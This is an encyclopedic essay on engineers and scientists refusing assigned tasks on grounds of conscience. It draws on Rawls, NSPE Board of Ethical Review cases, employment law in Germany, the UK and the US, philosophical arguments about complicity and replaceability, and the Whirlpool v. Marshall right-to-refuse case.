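# Conscientious refusal of assigned work by engineers and scientists

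## What counts as refusing a task on grounds of conscience

Conscientious refusal of assigned work means openly declining a particular task on moral grounds while intending to stay in the job. For example, a structural engineer might refuse to approve a drawing she thinks is unsafe but keep working on others. Engineers' professional bodies have given opinions on such cases since at least the 1960s. Similar cases now arise at companies that develop artificial intelligence, where a researcher may object to capability work, which makes an AI system able to do more, or to deployment work, which releases a system to users or adapts it to a customer's purpose.

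A refusal counts as conscientious if it meets four conditions. The employee refuses a particular task that the employer has assigned, but not the rest of the job. They refuse because they think the task is dangerous, unlawful or wrong, rather than just tedious or badly paid. They tell the employer that they are refusing. Finally, they want to keep the job, even if they expect to be dismissed. A well-known example is the nine Google engineers who declined in 2018 to build a security feature for military contracts.

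### Refusing the state and refusing an employer

The term "conscientious refusal" comes from political philosophy. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* that includes section 56, the philosopher John Rawls defined it as "noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order". His examples include a pacifist who will not serve in the army, Jehovah's Witnesses who will not salute the flag, and a soldier who disobeys an order he thinks is manifestly immoral. Rawls distinguished conscientious refusal from civil disobedience, which he defined as a public, nonviolent and political breach of law, usually meant to change the law or a government policy.

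People who commit civil disobedience address the majority and appeal to a conception of justice they believe it shares. Conscientious refusers need not address anyone beyond the authority that gave the order. Their reasons may be religious, or ones that hardly anyone around them accepts. They do not seek chances to disobey and would prefer never to receive the order. *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, describes these as tendencies more than strict rules. Henry David Thoreau refused to pay his poll tax in the 1840s in protest at slavery and the war against Mexico, then explained his political reasons in public, so his refusal was in good part civil disobedience. Rawls conceded that real cases often combine the two.

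Rawls thought civil disobedience was usually unjustified until people had tried the ordinary legal channels. But he thought a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil command while waiting for an appeal to higher authority. An engineer is in a similar position if her deadline falls before anyone has heard her complaint.

Refusing an employer's order is normally not a crime. At worst, the employee breaks a contract and risks a warning, a lost promotion or dismissal, whereas a conscript who refuses the state's order risks prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes a closer parallel, "rule departure", in which an official deliberately does not carry out a duty of office for reasons of conscience, usually without breaking any law.

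An employee has also agreed to take orders and can leave, whereas a conscript may have agreed but cannot leave. An employer can therefore argue that anyone who stays has accepted the work. The refuser can reply that nobody agrees in advance to every task a manager may think of. Professional codes complicate the comparison further. When an engineer cites a code that her manager, also an engineer, has to follow, she is appealing to shared principles, much as Rawls's civil disobedients do, although her audience is one manager and not the public.

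Rawls could more or less take it for granted that a refusal was open, because the authorities can see whether a conscript has reported for duty. He used the term "conscientious evasion" for cases where people can disobey unseen, such as covert breaches of a fugitive slave law. In employment, openness has to be a separate condition, because a manager often cannot see whether an engineer has started on a design.

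### Acts that resemble it

Much of the case material on engineers comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body whose Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific situations. The opinions are guidance rather than law, but they are useful here because the board often had to distinguish between acts that look alike to an outsider.

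Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, often outside the organisation, and a person can do it without refusing any work. In NSPE Case 82-5, an engineer at a large defence contractor reviewed subcontractors' plans, found what he considered excessive cost and delay, and urged management to reject the work. Management put a critical memorandum in his file and later placed him on three months' probation. He had not refused any task, since he had completed the review and was insisting on its findings. The board held that he had an ethical right, but no duty, to keep pressing his concerns or to go to the authorities.

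Resignation, which some researchers at Google DeepMind have chosen, does not count as refusal because the employee does not mean to stay. The two are easy to confuse when an employee withdraws from a whole project, and NSPE's Case 92-4, *Public Welfare*, shows the difference. An engineer's superior at a state environmental agency told him to draw up a construction permit for a power plant quickly and to avoid technical hang-ups. The engineer believed the permit would break federal air-pollution rules unless the plant had outside scrubbers to cut sulphur dioxide. He refused to issue it and gave his findings to his superior, but the department authorised it anyway. The board thought it ethical to refuse the permit and unethical to issue it. It also thought that withdrawing from further work on the project would have been unethical, because engineers should "stick to their guns" when public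 health is at stake.

Workers who strike over pay withhold their labour to get better terms, and usually don't object to the work itself. Strikes and joint pledges against a particular use of the work are forms of collective refusal, in which several employees refuse the same work together. The political theorist Michael Walzer discussed the right to strike in "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority" (1973), so the comparison between disobeying a government and disobeying a company is an old one.

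Declining a task for lack of competence differs from refusing it on grounds of conscience, though it can look like a moral stand because professional codes generally forbid engineers to take on work they cannot do properly. The objection is only to a particular person doing the task, so assigning a qualified colleague or providing training removes it. In Case 98-8, an engineer was asked to certify arms storage rooms at a military installation. According to NSPE's *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, the board decided the case on competence alone, and the rooms' military purpose did not directly enter into the decision.

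That later opinion, Case 25-1, is a borderline example. Engineer Z worked on equipment for loading live munitions, which would protect the crews from accidents and also make the weapons more effective. Engineer Z emailed the firm's leadership, promised to finish the current project, and asked to move afterwards to a team that did no munitions work. The board found this ethical. It hoped the firm could agree, and expected that Engineer Z would probably have to resign if it didn't. Engineer Z acted openly, for a moral reason, and wanted to stay, but was still doing the assigned task. The email is better read as a request for accommodation, meaning an arrangement that lets an employee avoid the work and keep the job. It would become a refusal if the firm assigned a new munitions project and Engineer Z said no.

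### Engineer Y and the condition of openness

Secretly leaving the work undone is the hardest of these similar acts to distinguish from refusal, because the motive may be just as good. NSPE's opinion *Silent Dissent* (Case 25-6) addresses this situation. Engineer Y was a licensed engineer at a company that designs and makes external fuel tanks for aircraft. A senior manager gave Engineer Y a set of technical prints and asked for a version with different details but essentially the same design by the end of the following month, for a possible contract. Engineer Y knew the field and its competing designs, and strongly suspected that the prints belonged to someone else.

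Engineer Y filed the prints away, told the manager they were "working on it", and quietly began to look for another job. They left before anyone pressed them for the design. Nobody at the company learned of the suspicion or that the work had never begun. Engineer Y may be hypothetical, since the board accepts hypothetical matters as well as real ones, according to a note in NSPE's *Silent Dissent*.

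The board could not decide whether the manager had acted ethically in handing over the prints, because the company might have had permission to use the design and Engineer Y had never asked. It found it unethical for Engineer Y to claim to be "working on it" while refusing to proceed, and to leave without mentioning the concerns or the untouched work. Engineer Y should have raised the matter with management at once, documented the reasons for refusing, and, if necessary, reported suspected misconduct to the authorities.

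The board based its reasoning mainly on honesty. Under the society's code, engineers must avoid deceptive acts, serve their employer as faithful agents, and tell the employer when they think a project will not succeed. The board held that the lie broke these duties whether or not the suspicion about the prints was correct. It called the suspicion fully reasonable, but was surprised that an engineer with ethical motives would break several provisions of the code. It also thought that Engineer Y had probably gained personally by using project time to look for a job.

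Silence also kept the manager from explaining where the prints came from, or from changing course if the source was improper. The board compared the case with an earlier opinion, Case 08-11, about a software engineer whose employer wanted a product built on proprietary code it had no licence for. That engineer had spoken up, and could properly insist that the company either obtain a licence or get a competent legal opinion that it was infringing nothing. If the company did neither, the engineer could resign, report it, or do both. These steps are not available to someone who has told nobody about the problem.

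The board took seriously the objection that some workplaces punish candour. It suggested that the company's climate might explain the behaviour, and cited writers on business ethics who hold that employers have a duty to provide channels for criticism. It still concluded that a bad culture does not justify lying. That conclusion seems right, but the opinion perhaps treats the fear of punishment a little too lightly, since it appeals to Engineer Y's "moral courage" without offering protection from the manager.

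The objection also matters less to the definition than it may seem to, because calling an act evasion does not settle whether it was wrong. Thoreau helped escaped slaves in secret, and few people now would think better of him if he had announced it. Evasion is kept separate from refusal because it gives the employer nothing to respond to. An employer who hears a refusal can accommodate it, argue with it or punish it, and a court can later examine what the employer did. Engineer Y also failed the condition of meaning to stay, but the act would have been evasion even if they had remained at the company for years with the prints in a drawer.

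### The right to direct work and the power to dismiss

An employment contract rarely lists every task, so the employer has the power to decide which tasks an employee does, called the right to direct work. In Germany, section 106 of the Trade Code lets the employer specify the content, place and time of work at its reasonable discretion, unless the contract, a works agreement, a collective agreement or a statute has already fixed them. Arbeitsgericht München explains this rule in *Arbeitsvertrag schränkt Weisungsrecht des Arbeitgebers ein* (2019), which concerns a dispute over moving a manager to another site.

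The German Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held in *Versetzung* (2017) that an unreasonable order does not bind the employee, even provisionally, so the employee need not obey first and go to court afterwards. However, an employee who refuses an order after wrongly judging it unreasonable has disobeyed a binding order.

An employer's options for responding to disobedience depend on the law of dismissal, which varies greatly between countries. In the United States the usual rule is at-will employment, under which an employer may dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason at all. An employee there who refuses work has no general claim to fair treatment and must find a specific rule that forbids the employer to punish that kind of refusal. A refusal covered by such a rule is called a protected refusal. Punishment for a refusal or a complaint, whether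 by dismissal, demotion or loss of pay, is called retaliation.

British law, by contrast, gives employees a general right not to be unfairly dismissed, but they currently need two years' service to bring an "ordinary" claim. From 1 January 2027 they will need six months, according to the UK government's *Factsheet*, and the cap on compensation, now the lower of £123,543 and a year's gross pay, will be removed. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) reported that regulations made in 2026 fix the date. About 6.3 million employees have between six months' and two years' service, so the change is large for anyone who might refuse a task early in a job. Awards are usually modest, with a median of £6,746 in 2023/24. Employees are already protected from their first day against discrimination and against dismissal for reasons the law treats as automatically unfair.

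Germany's Dismissal Protection Act generally covers people who have worked for more than six months in an establishment with more than ten employees. To dismiss them, the employer needs a reason based on the employee's person or conduct, or on urgent operational requirements. Courts normally expect a warning before a dismissal for misconduct, and they treat dismissal as a last resort. The dismissal may fail if the employee could work in another post at the same company. This gives the employer a legal reason to look for a transfer, which is a considerable advantage over at-will employment for someone who objects to a single project.

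### Three grounds of refusal

The ground of refusal is the reason the employee gives, which may be danger to life, breach of law or a professional code, or conscience alone. NSPE's board has treated these grounds differently. In Case 65-12, a group of engineers believed a product was unsafe, and the board held that they were justified in refusing to help make it as long as they believed this, though they would likely lose their jobs. In Case 61-10, the engineers objected to a commercial product's redesign that raised no safety question, and the board called it a business decision for management. NSPE warns in its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that opinions from before 1980, which include both of these, are there for historical purposes and may no longer be valid. The board nevertheless relied on Case 65-12 again in the power-plant opinion, where the engineer's ground was breach of law and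 the board thought he was obliged to refuse.

Refusals based on conscience alone receive less support. In NSPE's *Sustainability* (Case 22-10), a firm assigned an engineer intern named Wasser the irrigation details for a golf course in a semi-arid part of the United States. He refused openly, in a formal memorandum, because the system would waste fresh water and lower the water table. The board called the refusal "ethically permissible, but extreme", and said he had likely lost his job over it. It would have preferred him to do the work and offer the client greener options.

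Wasser cited the society's own code, which mentions sustainable development, rather than presenting his objection as a private conviction. The board replied that under the code engineers are only "encouraged" to follow those principles but "shall" act as faithful agents of their employer, and it treated his objection as personal. A board or court may therefore not accept an employee's own account of the grounds for refusing, and an employee who relies on a code needs to know which of its provisions are mandatory.

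The law distinguishes between grounds for refusal partly for practical reasons. A tribunal can test a claim of danger against technical evidence and a claim of illegality against the text of a statute. When a refusal rests on conscience alone, the tribunal can test little more than sincerity, and if every sincere objection were protected, employers could not rely on any assignment. Rawls likewise argued that the state cannot always defer to conscience, since sincerity would not excuse human sacrifice.

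However, the law sometimes gives weight to conscience. In a teaching case from TH Wildau, a German university of applied sciences, a print worker from a migrant family refuses in 2009 to print election brochures for the far-right NPD, some of them xenophobic. According to the accompanying extract from a Federal Labour Court decision, an employer who gives an order must weigh the interests of both sides, and the employee's basic rights count heavily. If the order affects none of those rights, the employer's business interest generally prevails.

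## When refusing a task is morally justified

Courts and review boards mostly decide whether an employer may punish a refusal, which is a separate question from whether the employee was right to refuse. Discussions of the second question often mix up three claims. Refusing may be permissible, meaning the employee does nothing wrong by declining the task. It may be obligatory, meaning she would do wrong by carrying it out. And other people may have to respect the refusal, by not punishing her or by offering an accommodation.

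Case 06-8 of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) concerned an engineer whom the Army Reserve was mobilising. NSPE's board noted that the society's code requires engineers to withdraw from and report a project only if it endangers public health, safety or welfare. The board also called following one's conscience a fundamental human right that no civil or military authority can take away. But it accepted that a serving officer generally cannot resign, and that in practice military law governs what he does. On that view, a refusal can be permissible even though the army need not accommodate it.

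Others should sometimes respect a refusal that rests on a mistake. If an engineer refuses a task because she sincerely but wrongly thinks a valve is unsafe, her manager still has a good reason not to punish her, because a firm that punishes honest errors about safety will receive fewer correct warnings.

Whether refusing a task is obligatory or only permissible matters to an engineer's colleagues. If she must refuse because of what the project does, then everyone who carries on with a similar task is doing wrong. She doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing if she claims only that she may refuse.

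### The argument from complicity

The usual argument that refusing is obligatory appeals to complicity, which means involvement in a wrong that is mainly someone else's. It has four premises:

1. The project does serious wrong.
2. The task contributes to that wrong.
3. A person should not contribute to serious wrong without sufficient reason.
4. In this case there is no sufficient reason.

If all four are true, the employee should not do the task. She could avoid it by refusing or by resigning, so the argument alone does not favour staying in the job. Showing only that refusal is permissible takes less, perhaps just that she reasonably believes the project is wrong and the task contributes to it.

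People often disagree about whether a project does serious wrong, and an engineer may see only part of it. Managers, regulators or voters may know of benefits that she doesn't. But carrying out the task also relies on somebody's judgement of the project, and she may know more than anyone about how the design could fail. Disagreement should make her check her facts and lower her confidence, but it need not stop her from refusing, since even a one-in-three chance that a product will kill people is a strong reason not to help make it. Disagreement is a more serious objection when a refusal rests on conscience alone, because further facts may not settle it.

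Employees also say that their own part is too small to count. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered this argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, even though no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

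Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. He contrasted this with harms that occur only past a sharp threshold, such as losing an election, where one more vote may change nothing. Engineering involves both kinds. Trimming one of many safety margins adds a small fraction of the harm, whereas giving final approval is more like casting a deciding vote.

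The qualification "without sufficient reason" is meant to keep a rule against contributing to serious wrong from forbidding almost everything. Taxpayers help to pay for unjust wars, and cleaners help an arms company to operate. The reason can be weaker when the contribution is slight. A cleaner may need no reason beyond earning a living, but the designer of a device for spraying nerve gas would need a far better one.

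Finally, the employee may have sufficient reason to do the task even if it contributes to wrongdoing. According to Schweitzer Online's description, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin, holds that contributing to wrongdoing remains wrong in itself but may be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve some greater good.

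Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist and committed pacifist, was asked to develop training software for a nuclear missile launch system. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Moral Conflicts and Full and Honest Disclosure* (2015) quotes his account. Borenstein had always avoided military projects, but he learned that the trainees would practise on the actual command computer, with little more than the word "SIMULATION" on the screen to tell them that a launch was not real. He thought this might cause an accidental nuclear war, and he got involved to make one less likely.

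Such reasons are easy to invent afterwards, especially for an employee who wants to keep her salary. Borenstein could name a particular danger and say how his work would reduce it. Someone who vaguely hopes to be a good influence on a bad project has a much weaker case, especially if she could offer to do a safer version of the task.

### How to grade a contribution

How strong a reason an employee needs to refuse a task depends partly on how much she contributes to the harm. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, whatever difference they make to it. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) explains that this contradicts the common assumptions that a person is accountable for a harm only if her action made a difference to it and only if she had control over it. Peter Levine's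 post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes Kutz's example of the bombing of Dresden, where so many crews took part that hardly any single crew affected the result.

Kutz relies instead on what he calls a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese, the picnic they are planning explains both purchases. Employees tend to deny having such an intention, and Kutz gives two examples to show why he doesn't believe them. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to think that some of them end up in land mines. He may dislike the company's aims, but Kutz thinks his constant dealings with it are enough to make him complicit. Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, does work funded by the Defense Department in a university laboratory, on technology that will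 probably go into weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

Pauer-Studer agrees with much of Kutz's argument but thinks it depends too heavily on psychology. Kutz says Miriam could not keep believing her own story, but some people deceive themselves without feeling any strain. Pauer-Studer would ask whether a person's description of her job as harmless is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation she works for. Pauer-Studer's main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge. Her test seems better for employees because it does not excuse someone for being sincerely confused about what her employer does.

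On Kutz's view, someone who refuses one task but stays in the job may still be complicit. Suppose the engineer turns down a module meant only for land mines and keeps designing others. He has probably stopped taking part in making mines if the other modules go only into washing machines. But if the company uses them in mines as well, he is about as complicit as before, and refusing has mostly changed how he feels about his role.

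In *On complicity and compromise*, a short summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity more narrowly, as a secondary contribution that causes or could cause a wrong committed by someone else. People who commit the wrong together are co-principals and bear full responsibility for it. People who have no causal effect on the wrong, such as someone who pardons it once it is over, may be blameworthy for other reasons but are not complicit.

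In Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), blame depends on four factors:

blameworthiness = f(badness of the wrong, responsibility, contribution, shared purpose)

A person is to blame for complicity only if she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that what she contributes to is wrong. She counts as knowing anything she could and should have found out, so an engineer does not avoid blame by leaving the project documents unread.

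*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary on Joseph Reagle's website, lists the parts of contribution as centrality, proximity, reversibility, timing, a role in planning, and responsiveness. Centrality includes how essential the act is to the wrong. Shared purpose, the extent to which the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants, makes her more blameworthy, but she can be to blame without it. An employee who works on a weapon she dislikes, only because she needs the salary, is therefore still complicit to some degree.

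The voluntariness requirement raises the question of how far fear of dismissal excuses an employee. Lepora and Goodin discuss a man who shoots a woman because someone has threatened to kill his wife. The killer does the worse act, but the person who threatened him is more to blame. Dismissal is a much smaller threat, though it might excuse a good deal if the employee has no savings and a visa that depends on the employer.

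At a missile company, the programmer who writes the guidance software and the clerk who runs the payroll may both know what the firm makes without wanting a war. The programmer's work is closer to the harm and more central to it, so she needs a stronger reason to continue. Employees draw such lines themselves. The worker in the US Supreme Court case Thomas v. Review Board (1981) was willing to make sheet steel but not tank turrets.

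Kutz can disregard the fact that someone else would have done a replaceable employee's work, but for Lepora and Goodin that fact presumably makes the employee's contribution less essential. On their view, an employee who does the work has still contributed to the wrong.

### George the chemist

The most common reply to the argument from complicity is probably "If I don't do it, someone else will." The best-known discussion is by the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming the children. An older colleague can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the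 job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, seems to have to tell George to accept the job. His family would be better off, the laboratory will exist either way, and the research would go more slowly with him than with his rival. Williams considered whether a utilitarian, the kind of consequentialist who counts only well-being, could avoid this answer by considering less direct effects. George might feel terrible about the work, but if taking the job is best, a utilitarian must regard those feelings as irrational and give them little weight. George might also set an example to others, but he is too obscure for that to matter much.

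Williams objected to this kind of reasoning because he held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. People build their lives around their deepest commitments, and Williams thought it absurd to demand that George drop one of his because of what another chemist would do. He argued that this demand would cut George off from his own actions and convictions. He called it an attack on George's integrity, meaning his wholeness more than his honesty.

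Williams's companion example is Jim, a traveller whom a captain invites to shoot one prisoner in exchange for the freedom of nineteen others. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) points out that he did not intend the two stories as simple counter-examples to utilitarianism. But he did write that in George's case the utilitarian solution "would be wrong".

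The contrast with Jim suggests that integrity has limits as a reason for refusing. It gives George good grounds for turning down the laboratory job, but it weakens when a person's refusal will cause the deaths of people in front of him. It also seems to support George's right to refuse better than it supports a duty for every chemist to refuse, since another chemist might not share his commitment.

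Some later consequentialists, including Peter Railton and Amartya Sen, have tried to give a better account of George's case by counting integrity itself among the goods to be weighed. Williams had already rejected this approach. He thought that once a man treats his deepest commitment as one satisfaction among others, he has conceded the argument in any serious case.

Glover relied more on the ordinary consequences of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, while the person who takes the job instead might not have done anything useful otherwise. His refusal may slightly improve the moral climate among scientists who respect him, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover was also suspicious of taking the job and working slowly, because it requires constant deception, and a habit of lying is hard to confine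 to one part of life. The same objection would apply to an engineer who accepts a task she objects to and quietly stalls.

Glover admitted that these effects do not always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, which is roughly George's situation, might still do best, on balance, to take the job. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either, because a full description of the act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and the answer then tends to be the same as before. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) notes that Glover also replied directly to Williams, under the heading "the Solzhenitsyn principle". He defended the view that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong.

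MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, makes a similar argument about careers. If an engineer turned down a job at a petrochemical company, someone else would take it, so by taking it she makes others worse off only if her work results in more carbon dioxide than her replacement's would. MacAskill treats objections based on harm to others separately from those based on the worker's integrity. This distinction is helpful because showing that nobody is worse off answers the objection from harm but largely fails to answer Williams's objection from integrity. MacAskill does not extend his defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man.

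George's example needs some adjustment before it applies to conscientious refusal, because he is offered a job rather than assigned a task. Unlike George, an employee has agreed to take orders and owes her employer some explanation for refusing. If she refuses and keeps her post, she can also still argue about the project from within, which George cannot do after turning down the job. But a single task is less likely than a career to conflict with a commitment around which someone has built a life, so an engineer who appeals to integrity over a minor task should probably expect more doubt than George.

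### What a refusal achieves

MacAskill illustrates replaceability with Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had not taken the job, her replacement would have saved nine, so she saves one extra life a week by taking it. The extra harm a worker does can be calculated the same way, by subtracting the harm a replacement would have done.

Suppose an engineer believes that a design has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would kill 500 people. Completing it then means ten expected deaths. Let *q* be the probability that someone else completes the design if she refuses, and *s* the expected deaths from that person's version. Refusing averts

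10 − *q* × *s*

expected deaths.

The delay caused by a refusal can itself reduce harm. Suppose a handover takes three months, with a 15% chance that someone finds and fixes the fault in that time. The substitute's version then causes harm in only 85% of cases, and refusing averts 10 − 0.85 × *q* × *s*.

| Substitute | *q* | *s* | Deaths averted, no delay | Deaths averted, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
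| Certain, and just as careful | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Certain, and less careful | 1 | 12 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Probable | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Scarce | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 8.3 |

A negative figure means that refusing makes things worse, as it might in George's case. Delay matters most when a substitute is certain, because it may then be all that the refusal achieves. It adds little when substitutes are scarce, since the refusal will probably stop the work altogether. Some refusals don't even cause a delay. In 1986, the engineer Allan McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger, but a superior signed instead and the launch was not delayed.

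"Someone else will do it" is therefore a claim about probabilities, but people usually make it without giving any. If there is even a 20% chance that nobody suitable steps in, refusing would avert two expected deaths here. The claim may be true of routine drafting but false of work that only a few people can do, so it matters how easily an AI company could replace one of its researchers.

The table leaves out the project's benefits, the harm refusing could do to the refuser, and any effect on colleagues. An open refusal also gives the manager a reason to re-examine the design, which could raise the chance of a fix well above 15%. None of this would persuade Kutz, who thinks an employee can be complicit even when refusing would achieve nothing.

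### Florman's objection

The American engineer and writer Samuel Florman thought engineers should be slower to refuse work. In "Moral Blueprints", a 1978 article in *Harper's*, he argued that if everyone is entitled to a doctor and a lawyer, then legitimate businesses, government agencies and citizens' groups should have access to expert engineering too. Engineers will therefore sometimes have to work for causes they do not believe in.

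Open Textbooks for Hong Kong presents this as a duty to set personal objections aside when society has approved the work. It illustrates the duty with a surgeon on call in a remote hospital who must operate on his worst enemy. Florman's own wording was milder. He said that engineers would do such work "within the limits of conscience". In Florman's *Sampler*, a collection of quotations from his books, he also wants engineers to be moral and to serve the public interest as they see it, but warns them against slogans such as "social responsibility".

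His view has some merit. Nobody elected engineers, and if enough of them refused to build a lawful dam or power station, a small profession could overrule a public decision. But most refusals are unlike the surgeon's. He dislikes the patient and has no objection to the operation, while an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon objects to the product and would refuse to build it even for a customer she liked. She is more like a doctor who thinks a procedure is wrong, and medicine often accommodates such doctors.

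The surgeon must also operate because nobody else can. Florman's argument requires that some engineer be available to each client, but it doesn't matter which one. If a willing colleague can take over, the client loses little when one engineer declines. If no colleague can, the employer can no longer say that her refusal would change nothing.

Society's approval of a product can also carry little weight. Often it means only that no law forbids the product, and the people who approved it may not have known what the engineer knows. An engineer has more reason to defer when a legislature had the relevant facts and debated the project, at least if her objection is about policy rather than a hidden danger.

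Florman also wrote that a system that relies on heroism is neither stable nor efficient. He has a point, which may support protecting people who refuse so that they need less heroism, but it does not count against refusal itself.

### Engineer Z and the munitions project

NSPE's Case 25-1 concerns equipment that protects munitions crews and also makes the weapons more effective. The case is a useful test because Engineer Z both continued the work and objected to it. Engineer Z was responsible for specifying the safety interlocks, which stop the equipment from operating in dangerous conditions, and for supervising prototype testing.

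The project is a serious wrong only if supplying these weapons is wrong, and NSPE's board expressly declined to decide on the ethics of war. If Engineer Z is right that supplying them is wrong, work on the interlocks contributes to that wrong. Engineer Z cannot claim ignorance, because the project documents state the military purpose. But the interlocks are much more central to protecting the crews than to killing anyone, and Engineer Z seems to share only the protective purpose. By Lepora and Goodin's measure, the contribution is real but fairly modest.

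Engineer Z also has a reason to finish this project that would not apply to the next one. A replacement who took over the interlocks halfway through might miss something and endanger the crews, like the less careful substitute in the table. Before a new project starts, the firm has time to find someone equally good. Finishing one job and refusing the next can therefore be consistent, although it may look like putting convenience before principle. Someone who thought that helping to deliver lethal force was wrong whatever the reason could not consistently finish the job and should stop at once.

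The board reached the same conclusion for different reasons. It held that Engineer Z acts as a faithful agent of the firm by completing the work, and that the email properly discloses a conflicting interest. It also suggested that staying on the project might be the most effective way for Engineer Z to save lives, comparing Engineer Z to the intern who could have offered his client a greener irrigation system. The comparison works for the interlocks but is less convincing for munitions work in general, since a client who wants weapons to work better is unlikely to welcome a proposal that makes them less lethal.

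The board considered it ethical either to work on such equipment or to decline. It said less about whether the firm must respect a refusal. It cited the code's duty to treat everyone with dignity and respect, but did not say that the firm had to agree to a transfer. A firm with many civilian projects could easily move Engineer Z and would need a good reason not to, while a firm that made only munitions equipment would have no other work to offer.

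## The legal right to refuse dangerous work

Many countries forbid employers to punish workers who refuse a task because it might kill or injure them. These laws usually protect only workers who would be in danger themselves, so they don't cover much of what engineers refuse to do. They may protect a maintenance worker who won't walk on a weak platform, but an engineer who won't approve the platform's design because someone else might fall through it usually needs a different rule. The leading American case, *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, involved a similar platform.

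### Whirlpool v. Marshall

Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried parts around the building. The company hung a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to protect the people below from falling parts. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *Ray Marshall, Secretary of Labor, Appellant, v. Whirlpool Corporation* (1979), described 13 miles of conveyors and a screen covering a third of the plant's floor area. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week on the screen, removing fallen parts and replacing the paper that caught dripping grease. They could usually stand on the iron frames that held the mesh, but sometimes had to step on the mesh itself.

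Several workers fell partly through the old mesh, and one fell all the way to the floor but survived. Others complained to their foremen, and in 1973 Whirlpool began to install heavier wire. On 28 June 1974 a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section that Whirlpool had not yet replaced. The company then made some repairs and forbade workers to step on either the mesh or the frames. They had to stand on mobile platforms and pull the parts out with hooks, which was more awkward.

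Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, thought dangerous sections remained. On 7 July they went to the maintenance superintendent, who disagreed but let them show their foreman the places that needed repair. Two days later, unhappy with the response, they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the number. Deemer spoke to an OSHA official that day.

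When the two men reported for the night shift on 10 July, their foreman walked on some of the frames and then ordered them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. The order seems to have broken the company's ban. The men refused. The personnel office made them clock out without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. Both apparently came back to work the next day without further trouble.

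The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which forbids employers to punish employees for exercising "any right afforded by" the Act. The Act does not mention a right to refuse work, but the Secretary had inferred a limited one and issued a regulation recognizing it. The dispute was over whether he had the power to do so. The trial judge found that the danger was real and that the men had acted in good faith, but he held the regulation invalid. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling, and in February 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation.

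The Sixth Circuit had pointed out that, without a right to refuse dangerous work, the Act would protect workers inconsistently. An employer could not dismiss a worker for leaving a hazard to telephone an inspector, because the worker would be exercising a right under the Act, but apparently could dismiss one who telephoned first and then stayed away from the hazard until the inspector arrived. The judges did not think a person's job should depend on knowing the difference. They also noted that Whirlpool had disciplined the men at about eleven at night, when there might have been no inspector to call.

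Whirlpool argued mainly from the Act's legislative history. Congress had dropped a proposal, nicknamed "strike with pay", that would have let workers stay away from toxic substances on full wages. It had also refused to let Labor Department officials shut down dangerous plants on their own authority. Justice Potter Stewart answered that "strike with pay" had nothing to do with sudden danger, since workers could have used it only after an official finding and a 60-day wait. Its opponents, he said, had mainly disliked the pay. Opponents of the shutdown proposal had feared giving officials unchecked power, and the regulation gave officials no power. Stewart also reasoned that the Act was meant to prevent deaths and that inspectors cannot be in every workplace around the clock.

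The Court recognised a narrow right, which Stewart expected workers to need rarely. Workers may keep away from the danger, but they cannot order the employer to remove it or to move other people away from it. If a court later finds that a worker acted unreasonably or in bad faith, the employer may discipline or dismiss him.

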